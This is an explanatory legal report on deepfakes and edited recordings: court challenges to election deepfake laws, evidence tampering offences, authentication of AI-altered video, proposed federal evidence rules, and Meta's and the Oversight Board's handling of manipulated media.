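Hawaii lost a similar case in January 2026. Its Act 191 prohibited distributing "materially deceptive media" without a disclaimer in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports that Judge Shanlyn Park found the law unconstitutional in a case brought by The Babylon Bee. She found that it discriminated by content and speaker, as the court had found in the California case.

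The Montana case involved edited photographs in mailers that attacked candidates' records. A political committee, Accountability in State Government, run with the former legislator Dan Bartel, sent them to voters. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the committee's lawyers, describes two kinds of picture. One showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pins with their preferred pronouns, to represent bills they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, to attack a vote for a higher fuel tax.

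Montana's law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated political material that aims to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive voters, if it appears within 60 days of an election. Three candidates complained about AI-generated political mailers to the state's election regulator, which opened an investigation. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* says the regulator conceded the day before a court hearing in August 2026.

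Judge Susan Watters ruled on 16 September that the law probably violates the First Amendment, and blocked the state from enforcing it against Bartel and the committee. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, reports that she decided the regulator's reversal hadn't ended the dispute. Like Mendez, she thought the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but the law wasn't narrow enough. The ruling is preliminary, so Montana can still defend the law as the case continues.

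The regulator's concession treats two very different edits alike. The picture of petrol pumps dispensing banknotes is obviously a visual joke, but a candidate could easily have held a pride flag at a rally. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) quotes state senator Janet Ellis, who stressed that Bartel's side had started with real images of the candidates. A reasonable voter might take the altered pictures as a record of something that happened, even if the candidates did support the bills. The flag pictures are therefore much closer to the limit of what *Hustler* protects.

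The Babylon Bee sued New Mexico on 11 August 2026 over HB 182, a 2024 law requiring a prominent disclaimer on covered political advertisements that use AI-generated or manipulated media. The site had published a mock travel advertisement in which an AI version of David Thomson, a state supreme court justice on the November ballot, ruled against any constitutional amendment "that lets people do things". The Piñon Post's *Babylon Bee says NM law ‘spoils the joke’* (2026) reports the site's argument that the disclaimer changes the content of its satire by announcing it. The facts favour the Bee under the *Hustler* test, since few viewers would think a sitting judge had said this in an advertisement.

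Minnesota's law has done better in court, though no court has upheld it against the main First Amendment objections in Kohls's case. The law makes it a crime to distribute some realistic deepfakes of candidates in the period before an election. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in September 2024. A federal judge refused to block it in January 2025 because Kohls's videos were clearly labelled as parody, so he wasn't at risk under the law, and because Franson had waited too long to sue. A federal appeals court later agreed.

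The California and Minnesota judges reached opposite conclusions about similar laws and the same creator's work. Mendez emphasised that people had mistaken the videos for real ones, and the Minnesota judge that Kohls had labelled them. The conclusion may depend on whether the judge considers the video as Kohls posted it or as someone else might repost it.

These rulings also protect only specific parties. Mendez's final order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, and Watters's order covers only Bartel and his committee. Another satirist in either state could cite a strong precedent but might still have to go to court.

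### The satire exception in the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would apply beyond elections, so a singer could use it against a cloned vocal track, and an office worker against a fabricated video. The bill also counts a real performance as a replica if it has been altered so much that its fundamental character has changed. That might cover some heavy edits, but probably not an ordinary slow-down filter.

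The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. Supporters, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the record companies' main trade association, argue that people need protection from AI copies and that these exceptions leave room for legitimate expression. The Motion Picture Association, whose members often make films about real people, pressed for explicit exceptions. Its lawyer Ben Sheffner told a Senate hearing in 2024 that film-makers need to know in advance what is legal, because fear of a lawsuit can stop a project even if the film-maker would win.

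Critics think the exceptions would do little good in practice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the bill would push platforms to remove material after a complaint and to use filters that keep copies from reappearing. A filter that detects Harris's voice can't reliably tell when somebody is making fun of her. Platforms also have a reason to remove doubtful recordings, since they risk damages if they leave up an unlawful replica and lose very little if they remove a parody by mistake. A satirist with a good legal defence might therefore still lose the audience while the joke is topical.

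The bill would discourage some abuse by penalising people who knowingly send false complaints, but a politician who sincerely believed that a cruel video wasn't satire could still complain without penalty. The exception also puts performers at risk, because anyone selling cloned voices could add the word "parody" to the title. The bill tries to prevent this by protecting only "bona fide" satire and parody, which lets courts reject shams but leaves honest creators less certain that their work is protected.

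It would also leave state laws on election-related replicas in place, so even if Congress passed it, a satirist who made a video like Kohls's would still have to consider laws like Montana's.

### The White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and activist, over a protest that had interrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. One of the church's pastors was also a local official in the federal immigration enforcement agency. Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photo of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The White House then posted an altered version on X in which she was sobbing and her skin appeared darker. The caption called her a "far-left agitator", and the post didn't disclose the change.

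When reporters asked about the picture, the White House pointed them to a post in which its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, had written, "The memes will continue." Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called the picture defamation and said she had been calm and rational.

A reasonable viewer would probably conclude from the altered picture that Levy Armstrong had broken down in tears, so calling it a meme doesn't make it satire. The arrest was real, people often cry when agents arrest them, and the edit wasn't exaggerated enough to make viewers doubt it. The White House account does publish obvious AI jokes, which helps the defence a little, but it also makes official announcements, and this post announced an arrest. Attentive viewers could discover the edit by comparing the picture with Noem's original, but anyone who saw only the altered version had no reason to look for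 another.

That would make the picture a false statement of fact, but a defamation claim could still fail. Crying isn't disgraceful, so she would have to argue that the picture made her seem weak or ashamed of the protest, and that this damaged her reputation. She might also count as a public figure and need to prove actual malice, which could be easier than usual because whoever altered her face knew the original showed no tears.

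The largest obstacle to a libel claim is that the White House published the picture. Federal law generally bars libel claims against the US government. If an official is sued for something done within the scope of the job, the government usually becomes the defendant instead, so the same bar applies. An ordinary person who posted the same picture would have no such immunity. But the First Amendment protects people from the government, so the White House can't easily rely on it as a satirist would.

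The picture was also more serious than most political mockery because it showed a criminal defendant. Potential jurors could have seen it and taken the tears as a sign of guilt, and the false picture came from the same government that was prosecuting her. A judge can respond by questioning jurors about what they have seen or restricting public statements about the case. Defence lawyers can also cite such a post as evidence that a prosecution is vindictive. That argument rarely succeeds, because they have to show the prosecutors' motive for bringing the charges, and a picture posted by the president's communications staff is only indirect evidence of it.

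## When does editing a recording become evidence tampering?

An edit that defames nobody can still be a crime if someone makes it to mislead an investigator or a court. Under tampering statutes, whether an edit is a crime depends more on what the editor intended, and on whether an investigation or proceeding was under way or expected, than on the editing technique. A crude trim can therefore be a felony, and a recording can be heavily processed and still be a proper exhibit.

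### The offences

The broadest federal offence, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, applies to anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to impede, obstruct or influence a federal matter. An investigation need not have begun. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, refers to an "actual or contemplated investigation".

A second federal offence, 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c)(1), covers tampering with evidence for use in an "official proceeding", such as a federal trial, a grand jury or a hearing in Congress. The person who tampers must act "corruptly", meaning with a wrongful purpose, and must intend to make the record less reliable or less available. The proceeding need not have begun, but courts generally require that the person could foresee it.

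California's law is narrower about intent but covers state cases. A 2015 bill added digital images and video recordings to Section 141 of the California Penal Code. Before that, the section mentioned only "physical matter", as the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 256* explains.

Canada's criminal law, by contrast, is national, so prosecutors don't have to show that a case is federal. Section 137 of the Criminal Code also specifically prohibits fabricating evidence.

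| Offence | Act | Intent | Proceeding | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1519 | Altering, destroying, concealing or falsifying a record | To impede, obstruct or influence the matter | A federal agency's matter or a bankruptcy case, existing or contemplated | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c)(1) | Altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing a record, or trying to | To impair its integrity or availability as evidence | A federal official proceeding, pending or foreseeable | 20 years |
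| California Penal Code § 141(a) | Altering, making, planting, hiding or moving physical matter, a digital image or a video | To get someone charged, or to have the item wrongfully pass as genuine | A criminal charge, trial, proceeding or inquiry | Misdemeanour |
| Criminal Code of Canada, s. 137 | Fabricating anything | To mislead, and to have it used as evidence | A judicial proceeding, existing or proposed | 14 years |

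Suppose a shop's security camera in California records a fight between a guard and a customer, and the owner cuts the first 20 seconds, in which the guard shoves the customer. If the owner posts the short version online before anyone thinks of calling the police, it is misleading and may defame the customer, but it probably isn't tampering. If the owner gives it to the police as the whole recording so that they will charge the customer, section 141 applies. If the customer has complained of racial discrimination to the US Justice Department and the owner makes the cut to influence that complaint, section 1519 also applies. If the owner hands over both the full video and the short clip and says where the cut is, there is no offence.

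Evidence tampering requires an intent to affect a case, not just knowledge of it. The officer in Westbrook who altered a photo of seized drugs was editing a picture of evidence, but only wanted to add a badge.

California's section 141 doesn't mention audio, so a prosecutor with a doctored voice memo would have to argue that the file is "physical matter" or use another law. The obvious choice is section 134, which makes it a felony to prepare a false record, or any other false "matter or thing", in order to produce it as genuine in a legal proceeding. Section 1512(c)(1) also has a gap, because it lists altering a record but not inventing one. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that creating false evidence could fall under the next paragraph.

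*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against that person without explaining why on the public docket. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI was involved, and the informant's guilt didn't depend on whether it was.

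### How to process a recording properly

Lawyers and police edit evidence all the time. They cut a ten-hour security tape to the relevant two minutes, brighten a dark car park and blur the faces of children. Forensic examiners keep such edits honest by making sure that anyone can trace the exhibit back to the original:

1. Preserve the original file, without opening it in software that might save over it.
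2. Compute a hash of it, the short code that changes whenever the content does.
3. Make a copy, check that its hash matches, and edit only the copy.
4. Log each step, including the software version and settings.
5. Hash the finished exhibit, and give the other side the original, the exhibit and the log.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Matching codes show only that the file hasn't changed since someone first computed the hash. If a witness doctors a video on Monday and the police hash it on Tuesday, the codes will match at trial even though the video is false.

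With a log of the edits, an expert for the other side can apply the same filters to the original and should get the same exhibit. This is straightforward with a brightness filter but can be impossible with a generative tool, which may give a different result each time unless the examiner has recorded the model version and the random starting value, and the company still offers that version.

A lawyer who wants jurors to understand a muffled 12-second exchange could play the original first, then a copy slowed to half speed with "slowed to 50%" displayed throughout. The software can slow the video by showing every frame twice. An examiner should turn off any option that creates new frames for smoother motion, because those frames would show positions that the camera never recorded.

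Whether this exhibit is proper also depends on what the lawyer wants to prove. It is a reasonable way to show which words the speaker used, but a very poor way to show whether the speaker was drunk, even with the label. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading jurors substantially outweighs its value, so a judge could well admit the clip as evidence of the words but not of whether the speaker was drunk.

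Courts have allowed slow motion even in murder trials. In *Commonwealth v. Jordan* (2013), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the use of slowed footage of a robber shooting a police officer, in part because the jurors had also seen it at normal speed. Playing both versions is sensible, but the slow-motion experiments suggest that it only partly removes the impression of intent that slowing the footage adds.

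### Why a judge excluded an AI-enhanced video

Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021 and said he had acted in self-defence. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a phone. At Puloka's murder trial, his lawyers wanted to show a version of the video that an editor had sharpened with AI software from Topaz Labs.

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), Judge Leroy McCullough refused to admit the defence's AI-enhanced version of a phone video. Washington's courts admit the results of a new scientific method only if specialists in the field generally accept the method, and the defence hadn't shown that forensic video analysts accepted AI enhancement. The prosecution's expert said that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original and did not accurately show what the phone had recorded. McCullough also objected that the software used "opaque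 methods", and he feared that arguments about how it worked would turn into a trial within the trial.

The enhanced video had sixteen times as many pixels as the bystander's original, so the software had to add fifteen pixels for each original one. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but it uses a fixed formula to blend neighbouring ones, so a blurry object gets larger and stays blurry. An AI enhancer fills in detail based on its training images. If a dark smudge in someone's hand could be a phone or a gun, the software may draw a clear phone or a clear gun. This is harmless in a holiday video but unacceptable in a self-defence case, where the verdict may depend on what people were holding.

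Nobody treated the enhancement as tampering. The defence disclosed what it had done, and the original remained available to the jury. Disclosure protected Puloka's lawyers from an accusation of fraud but did not make the exhibit reliable. The ruling came from a single trial court and doesn't bind others, and forensic analysts might accept some AI methods after proper testing. For now, a tool asked to "enhance this for court" should avoid inventing detail, and tell the user if it can't.

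### Authentication

Before a jury sees a recording, the party offering it has to authenticate it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) describes the test in Federal Rule 901(a) as a low standard that requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party says it is. The judge doesn't have to believe that the recording is genuine, only that a reasonable jury could find that it is. A witness who was there can usually supply that evidence by saying that the video looks right.

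Whether an edited recording is an authentic exhibit or a false one can depend on how the party presenting it describes it. "The interview of 3 May, slowed to half speed" may be an accurate description, but the same file would be a fake if the lawyer called it just "the interview of 3 May".

Although the standard is low, a fabrication can still fail badly. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted what they said was a witness's video testimony. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was flat and disjointed, her face was blurry, and she twitched and repeated the same expressions every few seconds. The witness was a real person who appeared in other evidence, but the judge concluded that AI had generated this testimony.

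Kolakowski dismissed the whole case in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in November. The plaintiffs argued that she had suspected the video was fake without proving it. She didn't need a criminal conviction, because judges can penalise parties who abuse the court's process. Dismissal was as severe a penalty as a civil court can impose on a plaintiff, since it also ended whatever honest claims they had. But the judge caught the fake because it was poorly made. Detecting a better one would have required a closer look at the file's history or a phone call to the witness.

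The opposite danger is that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. A woman in Iowa received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand. The police never recovered the device that made the video or established its digital history (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The defendant argued that prosecutors couldn't authenticate the video without a witness to the events or the filming, and that AI could have produced it.

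The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the defendant's conviction in *State v. Amyda* on 9 October 2026. It held that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a recording and that the woman's detailed testimony was enough. The defendant had also invoked the best-evidence rule, which allows a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. His lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but identified nothing wrong with this video, and the court said speculation did not raise a genuine question.

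The decision seems right. A stranger would have struggled to fake the bedroom, the clothes and the tattoo together, and a rule that excluded every recording with a missing original would help abusers who destroy their phones. Still, the woman was asleep, so she could confirm that the details matched but not that the event had happened as shown. Someone who knew her and had photos of the room could in principle have made a convincing fake. It was the jury's job to weigh that possibility, ideally with evidence about this particular video.

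Canadian courts have taken much the same approach. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council released guidelines to help federally appointed judges deal with AI and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Under the guidelines, judges shouldn't accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but they shouldn't dismiss it without consideration either. The guidelines cite *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario judge accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

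### The proposed federal rules

The US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted one rule for fabricated recordings and another for the output of AI systems, but neither is in force.

Draft Rule 901(c) would create a special procedure for suspected deepfakes. The party challenging a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of it. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee's draft note says that a witness's word would not ordinarily meet this higher standard, because a good fake can fool an honest witness.

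Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested listing facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa's account gives eight:

- missing or strange metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
- a derived file without the native one
- gaps in the record of who held the file
- audio or synchronisation glitches
- the party's known use of generative AI tools
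- independent evidence that contradicts the recording

An innocent person could easily trigger several of these signs. For example, someone might use an AI tool to reduce wind noise, save over the original and send the result through a messaging app. They would then have used AI, have no native file and probably have lost the metadata. A tool could prevent most of this trouble by keeping the original and logging its edits.

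Under this draft, the *Amyda* defendant could have pointed to the missing device and digital history. That probably wouldn't have been enough, because a file can lose its history in many ways unrelated to AI.

The draft also has a significant gap because it covers only fabrication by generative AI. A witness recording slowed with an ordinary filter, or a confession made by splicing, would stay under the existing low standard, even though a spliced confession can be just as false as a generated one. The committee is considering whether the rule should cover all AI instead, but that would still leave out most cheapfakes, which are made with ordinary editing tools. If the rule covered those too, lawyers could challenge nearly every exhibit, since nearly all have been through some editing software.

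Proposed Rule 707 deals with acknowledged AI output, such as a program's conclusion that two faces match. If a party offers such output without an expert, and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet the reliability standards for experts. The committee's May 2026 revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, and would require advance notice to the other side. The rule might cover an AI-enhanced video offered by a technician who only ran the software. It wouldn't replace Rule 901, because someone can feed a fake file into a generally reliable system.

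The committee postponed both proposals in May. One reason was a survey of judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Of the 931 judges who responded, 15 (under 2 percent) said that a litigant had challenged a recording as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it only once. But the survey counted only challenges, so it missed fakes that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which hear most divorces and custody disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

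On 15 October the committee heard from a panel of specialists in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she doubted any scientific method could detect AI images in future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the newest ones from real pictures. Both have worked on the labelling systems that would become more valuable if detection failed, though they may still be right. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

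Waiting has some merit, because a rule written for today's generators could soon become outdated and the existing rules handled *Mendones* and *Amyda* well enough. But both cases were fairly easy. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises an article pointing out that the federal rules assume judges, jurors and lawyers can distinguish genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. If they can't, cross-examining an honest but mistaken witness won't help much.

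Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November.

### Workplaces, insurers and schools

Most disputes about recordings never reach court. A human resources manager, an insurance adjuster or a head teacher looks at a clip and decides what to do, often within days and without forensic help. Tampering statutes may not apply to these decisions, but other laws often do.

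In the US, a worker who complains of harassment inside a private company can also take the complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency. A worker who cuts a recording of a supervisor with that next step in mind could violate section 1519 before contacting the agency, even though the internal complaint isn't a federal proceeding. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant recordings. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets a judge impose penalties if the company loses them through carelessness and nothing can replace them, though the harshest penalties require intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. A manager who trims the only copy of a security video to save disk space may therefore expose the company to penalties without meaning to deceive anyone.

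With insurance, the main offence is fraud, which can be committed when no investigation or lawsuit is under way. A driver who adds a crack to a photo of a bumper and claims for the repair is trying to get money by deception, whereas a driver who brightens the photo to show the adjuster a real crack is not. Allianz said in 2024 that cases of doctored images and documents at its UK business had risen by 300 percent in a year. The figure covers only detected cases, so some of the rise may reflect better checking.

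Schools have less money for investigations than insurers do, and an accusation spreads quickly among parents. In January 2024, an audio recording circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks about students and staff. The school system put him on leave. He and his family received threats, and police guarded his home.

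The recording was fake. Police said Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had made it with AI after Eiswert began looking into whether he had misused school money. Darien had sent it to a few staff members from an anonymous account, and one teacher passed it on to a student she knew would spread it. One forensic expert found traces of AI generation and background noise added afterwards to make the recording sound real. A second, Hany Farid, concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. Police also said Darien had used the school's network to look for AI tools.

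Police arrested Darien in April 2024. A year later he entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school operations, accepting that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but not admitting guilt. He received four months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges, which included retaliating against a witness. Eiswert moved to another school.

Darien's four-month sentence isn't directly comparable with the 20 years that federal law allows for falsifying a record. No federal agency was investigating Eiswert, and the offence that Darien was convicted of concerned the disruption at the school, not the truth of the recording. The case also shows that a fabrication can do most of its harm before any formal inquiry begins. Eiswert received threats in January, but the forensic report that cleared him didn't come until April.

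### Signs that an editing tool could notice

Some requests mention a proceeding outright, with words such as "exhibit", "for my lawyer", "the adjuster", "HR" or "custody hearing". Other signs appear in the file. Police body-camera footage usually has a date, time and device number in the corner, and lawyers stamp documents and images with exhibit labels and serial numbers. File names such as "incident" or "claim photo" are weaker clues.

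An agent can often see more than the request, because it works among the user's files. It may find a lawyer's letter telling employees to keep all recordings, or a folder that also contains a police report. It may also know where the finished file is going, such as a court's filing website or an insurer's claim form. These are better clues than the wording of the request, because a user who wants to deceive the tool would have to hide them as well as disguise the request.

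Mentioning court does not suggest that the user is tampering, since the people who most often edit evidence are lawyers, police and victims with good reasons to do it. A tool that refused every request containing the word "court" would mainly obstruct honest work. A request is much more suspicious if the user wants to hide the edit, for example by removing the clock from security footage, copying the original's creation date onto the altered file, or smoothing over a cut so that nobody can hear it. A lawyer who has to remove a confidential passage normally wants the edit to be obvious, with a tone or a black screen that shows where the gap is and how long it lasts.

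Signs of a proceeding are therefore more useful for deciding how to edit a recording than whether to edit it. If a user asks an agent to slow a clip for a hearing, the agent can save the result as a new file, leave the original untouched, record the settings and offer to add an on-screen label showing the speed. This takes nothing away from an honest user, while a dishonest one has to ask for the label to be removed. But these precautions won't be triggered if nobody mentions the proceeding. If Darien had asked an AI tool for a recording of an angry man complaining about his colleagues, the request alone would not have revealed that he wanted to get a principal fired.

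## How do online platforms treat manipulated recordings?

Platforms judge far more edited recordings than courts do, and they can remove a video, label it or limit its spread. In 2020, Facebook's rule on manipulated video applied only to videos made or edited with AI. Its owner, Meta, now pays more attention to whether a recording is likely to mislead people about something important, and usually relies on a label if the recording breaks no other rule. As a result, the rules now cover cheapfakes, which are made without AI. But Meta seldom applies its strongest labels, and experiments suggest that labels only partly correct a false impression.

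### Meta's 2020 rule

Meta (2020) banned videos that would make an average person believe someone had said words they never said, if AI had merged, replaced or superimposed content to make the video look authentic. The ban applied only if the edit went beyond improving clarity or quality and was hard for an average person to notice. It didn't cover parody, satire, or videos edited to leave out or reorder words.

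The rule wouldn't have covered the BBC's splice of Trump's speech or the slowed Pelosi video, which was made with ordinary software and didn't change her words.

Facebook's exemption for edits that remove words is hard to defend, because a cut can reverse what a speaker meant. In March 2020 a clip circulated in which Joe Biden seemed to say "we can only re-elect Donald Trump". The clip left out what he said next, which was that this would happen if Democrats kept attacking each other. Twitter labelled the clip "manipulated media", its first use of a rule adopted weeks earlier. Facebook's ban didn't apply, though its outside fact-checkers could still rate the clip.

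A narrow ban on fake speech was easier to enforce than a rule against misleading cuts would have been. Almost every television interview leaves out some words, so moderators would have had to compare clips with full recordings and decide whether the missing part mattered. Meta later said it had considered fake speech the most misleading kind of manipulation and the easiest to detect reliably.

### The looped video of Joe Biden

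In October 2022 Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter. He put an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. A seven-second clip posted on Facebook the following May repeated the moment his hand touched her, so that he seemed to be groping her. The caption called him a "sick pedophile".

A user who wanted an edited clip of President Biden removed appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its policy recommendations aren't. In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the majority left the clip up because it was made without AI and misrepresented Biden's actions rather than his words. They also thought the looping was so obvious that viewers would recognize the footage as edited.

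The last reason is the weakest. A viewer can notice that a clip repeats and still conclude that Biden touched his granddaughter improperly, and the majority accepted that the video might mislead people about the event. A minority wanted to remove the video even under the existing rules, because it presented false evidence of a serious crime. They considered it defamatory and harmful to elections, and doubted that milder measures would prevent the harm.

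This post had about 30 views and no shares, so leaving it up did little damage. Other copies of the video had gone viral in January 2023, and fact-checkers had rated many of them. But they had rated the video and caption together, so Meta's matching software didn't apply the ratings to a post with a different caption.

The Oversight Board called Meta's 2020 rule "incoherent" because its limits had little to do with harm. The rule covered video but not audio, although a fake phone call gives listeners fewer clues that something is wrong. It covered invented words but not invented actions. It also treated AI edits differently from other edits, although other edits may be just as misleading and Meta couldn't reliably tell the two apart at scale.

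The Board also thought Meta had to identify a harm beyond people being misled, such as interference with voting. It recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and instead label the recording itself and every identical copy. It warned that removing a video can make people suspect a cover-up.

Meta agreed, and its *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) set out a plan to start labelling AI content more widely in May 2024 and to stop removing videos solely under the old rule in July. Meta had surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82 percent favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they didn't say. The survey is good evidence that labels are popular, but it didn't test whether they work.

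Meta's new policy covers more kinds of manipulation than its old one but is less strict. Meta can now label cheapfakes. A deepfake that shows a politician saying something they never said, which Meta would have removed in 2020, can stay up unless it breaks another rule.

### What Meta's labels mean

Photographers soon complained that Meta's first label, "Made with AI", appeared on real photos they had only retouched. It appeared because their software had recorded the use of an AI feature in the file's metadata. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. That September, it moved the label into a menu if content had been edited with AI but not generated by it. This was fairer to photographers, but it made the label easier to miss on edited photos that were misleading.

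Meta now uses three labels:

- **AI Info** indicates that someone used AI. Meta's software adds it to still images when it finds standard metadata. For video and audio, it usually depends on the person who posts the file disclosing the use of AI.
- **High Risk** is for realistic recordings that someone has digitally created or altered, with or without AI, and that pose a "particularly high risk" of materially deceiving the public about something important.
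- **High Risk AI** has the same requirements, plus reliable signs that someone used AI.

Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the two High Risk labels, and only after a person has reviewed the recording, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). The labels don't reduce a post's reach on Facebook or remove it from recommendations, but users who try to reshare it may see a warning first. A "false" or "altered" rating from a fact-checker can reduce a post's reach, but Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users.

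Meta also requires people to disclose realistic video or audio that they have digitally created or altered. It told the Board that it penalises only repeated failures to disclose, and only when a case reaches its specialist staff. Someone trying to deceive viewers therefore has little reason to comply.

### A protest in Serbia and a ruined street in Haifa

In March 2025, Philippine authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to the Netherlands to face the International Criminal Court. A video then appeared on Facebook that seemed to show a crowd in the Netherlands chanting his name. The footage came from an unrelated protest in Serbia, and some people in it were carrying Serbian flags. Someone had added the chants, a patriotic Filipino song and the word "Netherland".

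The original post drew about 100,000 views. Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, but this one had different audio and captions, so Meta didn't treat it as a match. It went into a queue that fact-checkers didn't have time to finish. Meta did temporarily rank it lower in the feeds of users outside the US.

In *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* (November 2025), the Oversight Board agreed that the post should stay up because it didn't mislead anyone about how or where to vote. But the Board thought the post needed a High Risk label because the altered video could deceive people about a major public event. The decision confirms that the label can apply to real footage with new sound and a false caption, which the 2020 rule would not have covered.

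The Board also asked Meta to explain its labels publicly, including which events count as critical. In February 2026, Meta declined to change the public rule, calling it comprehensive, but promised more detailed guidance for staff (*Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants*, 2025). So people who edit videos still can't see the full criteria for a label.

The next case began on 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran. A Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, with text claiming that it was live from Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. When the Board later raised the case, Meta's policy team decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

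The Board ruled in March 2026 that Meta should have applied a High Risk AI label. It didn't require removal, because Meta removes such misinformation only if it is likely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, and this video was not likely to do so. Some members thought a label wasn't enough during a war, and that Meta should also have shown the video to fewer people or stopped recommending it. That view is persuasive, since a label doesn't help people who scroll past without reading it, while reduced distribution means fewer people see the false video.

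After the Oversight Board asked who ran the page, Meta disabled three accounts for breaking other rules, which removed the page and the video. The accounts' behaviour was easier to judge than the harm from the video. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (2026) also recommended a separate policy for AI content, much more frequent use of High Risk labels, and Content Credentials on everything Meta's own AI tools produce.

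### The faked Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video of a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". She had never said it, and the sound didn't quite match her lips. The councillor and another user reported the video, but no human reviewed either report or the appeals that followed. The album containing the video received more than 5,000 views.

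In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta defended leaving the video up without a label. The company thought the remark accused only some refugees of crimes, and that the video was unlikely to deceive the public because it seemed "intended for comedic effect".

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) ordered Meta to remove the video in September. The majority decided it was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority disagreed because they thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions and deserved more protection as political speech.

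The Board also considered what Meta should have done if the video hadn't been hateful. Most members would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred the milder AI Info label. Another would have removed the video because the potential harm was serious and Meta rarely applies its labels. Their argument was good, because the majority's solution depended on a label that Meta had refused to apply even after the Board asked about the video.

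Meta therefore had to remove the video because of what the fake words said about refugees; the false portrayal of the councillor wasn't enough on its own. The majority's reasoning suggests that a fake video of her admitting to making false expense claims could have stayed up with a label, though it might have damaged her reputation as much. She also couldn't rely on Meta's bullying rules, which give public figures less protection than private adults.

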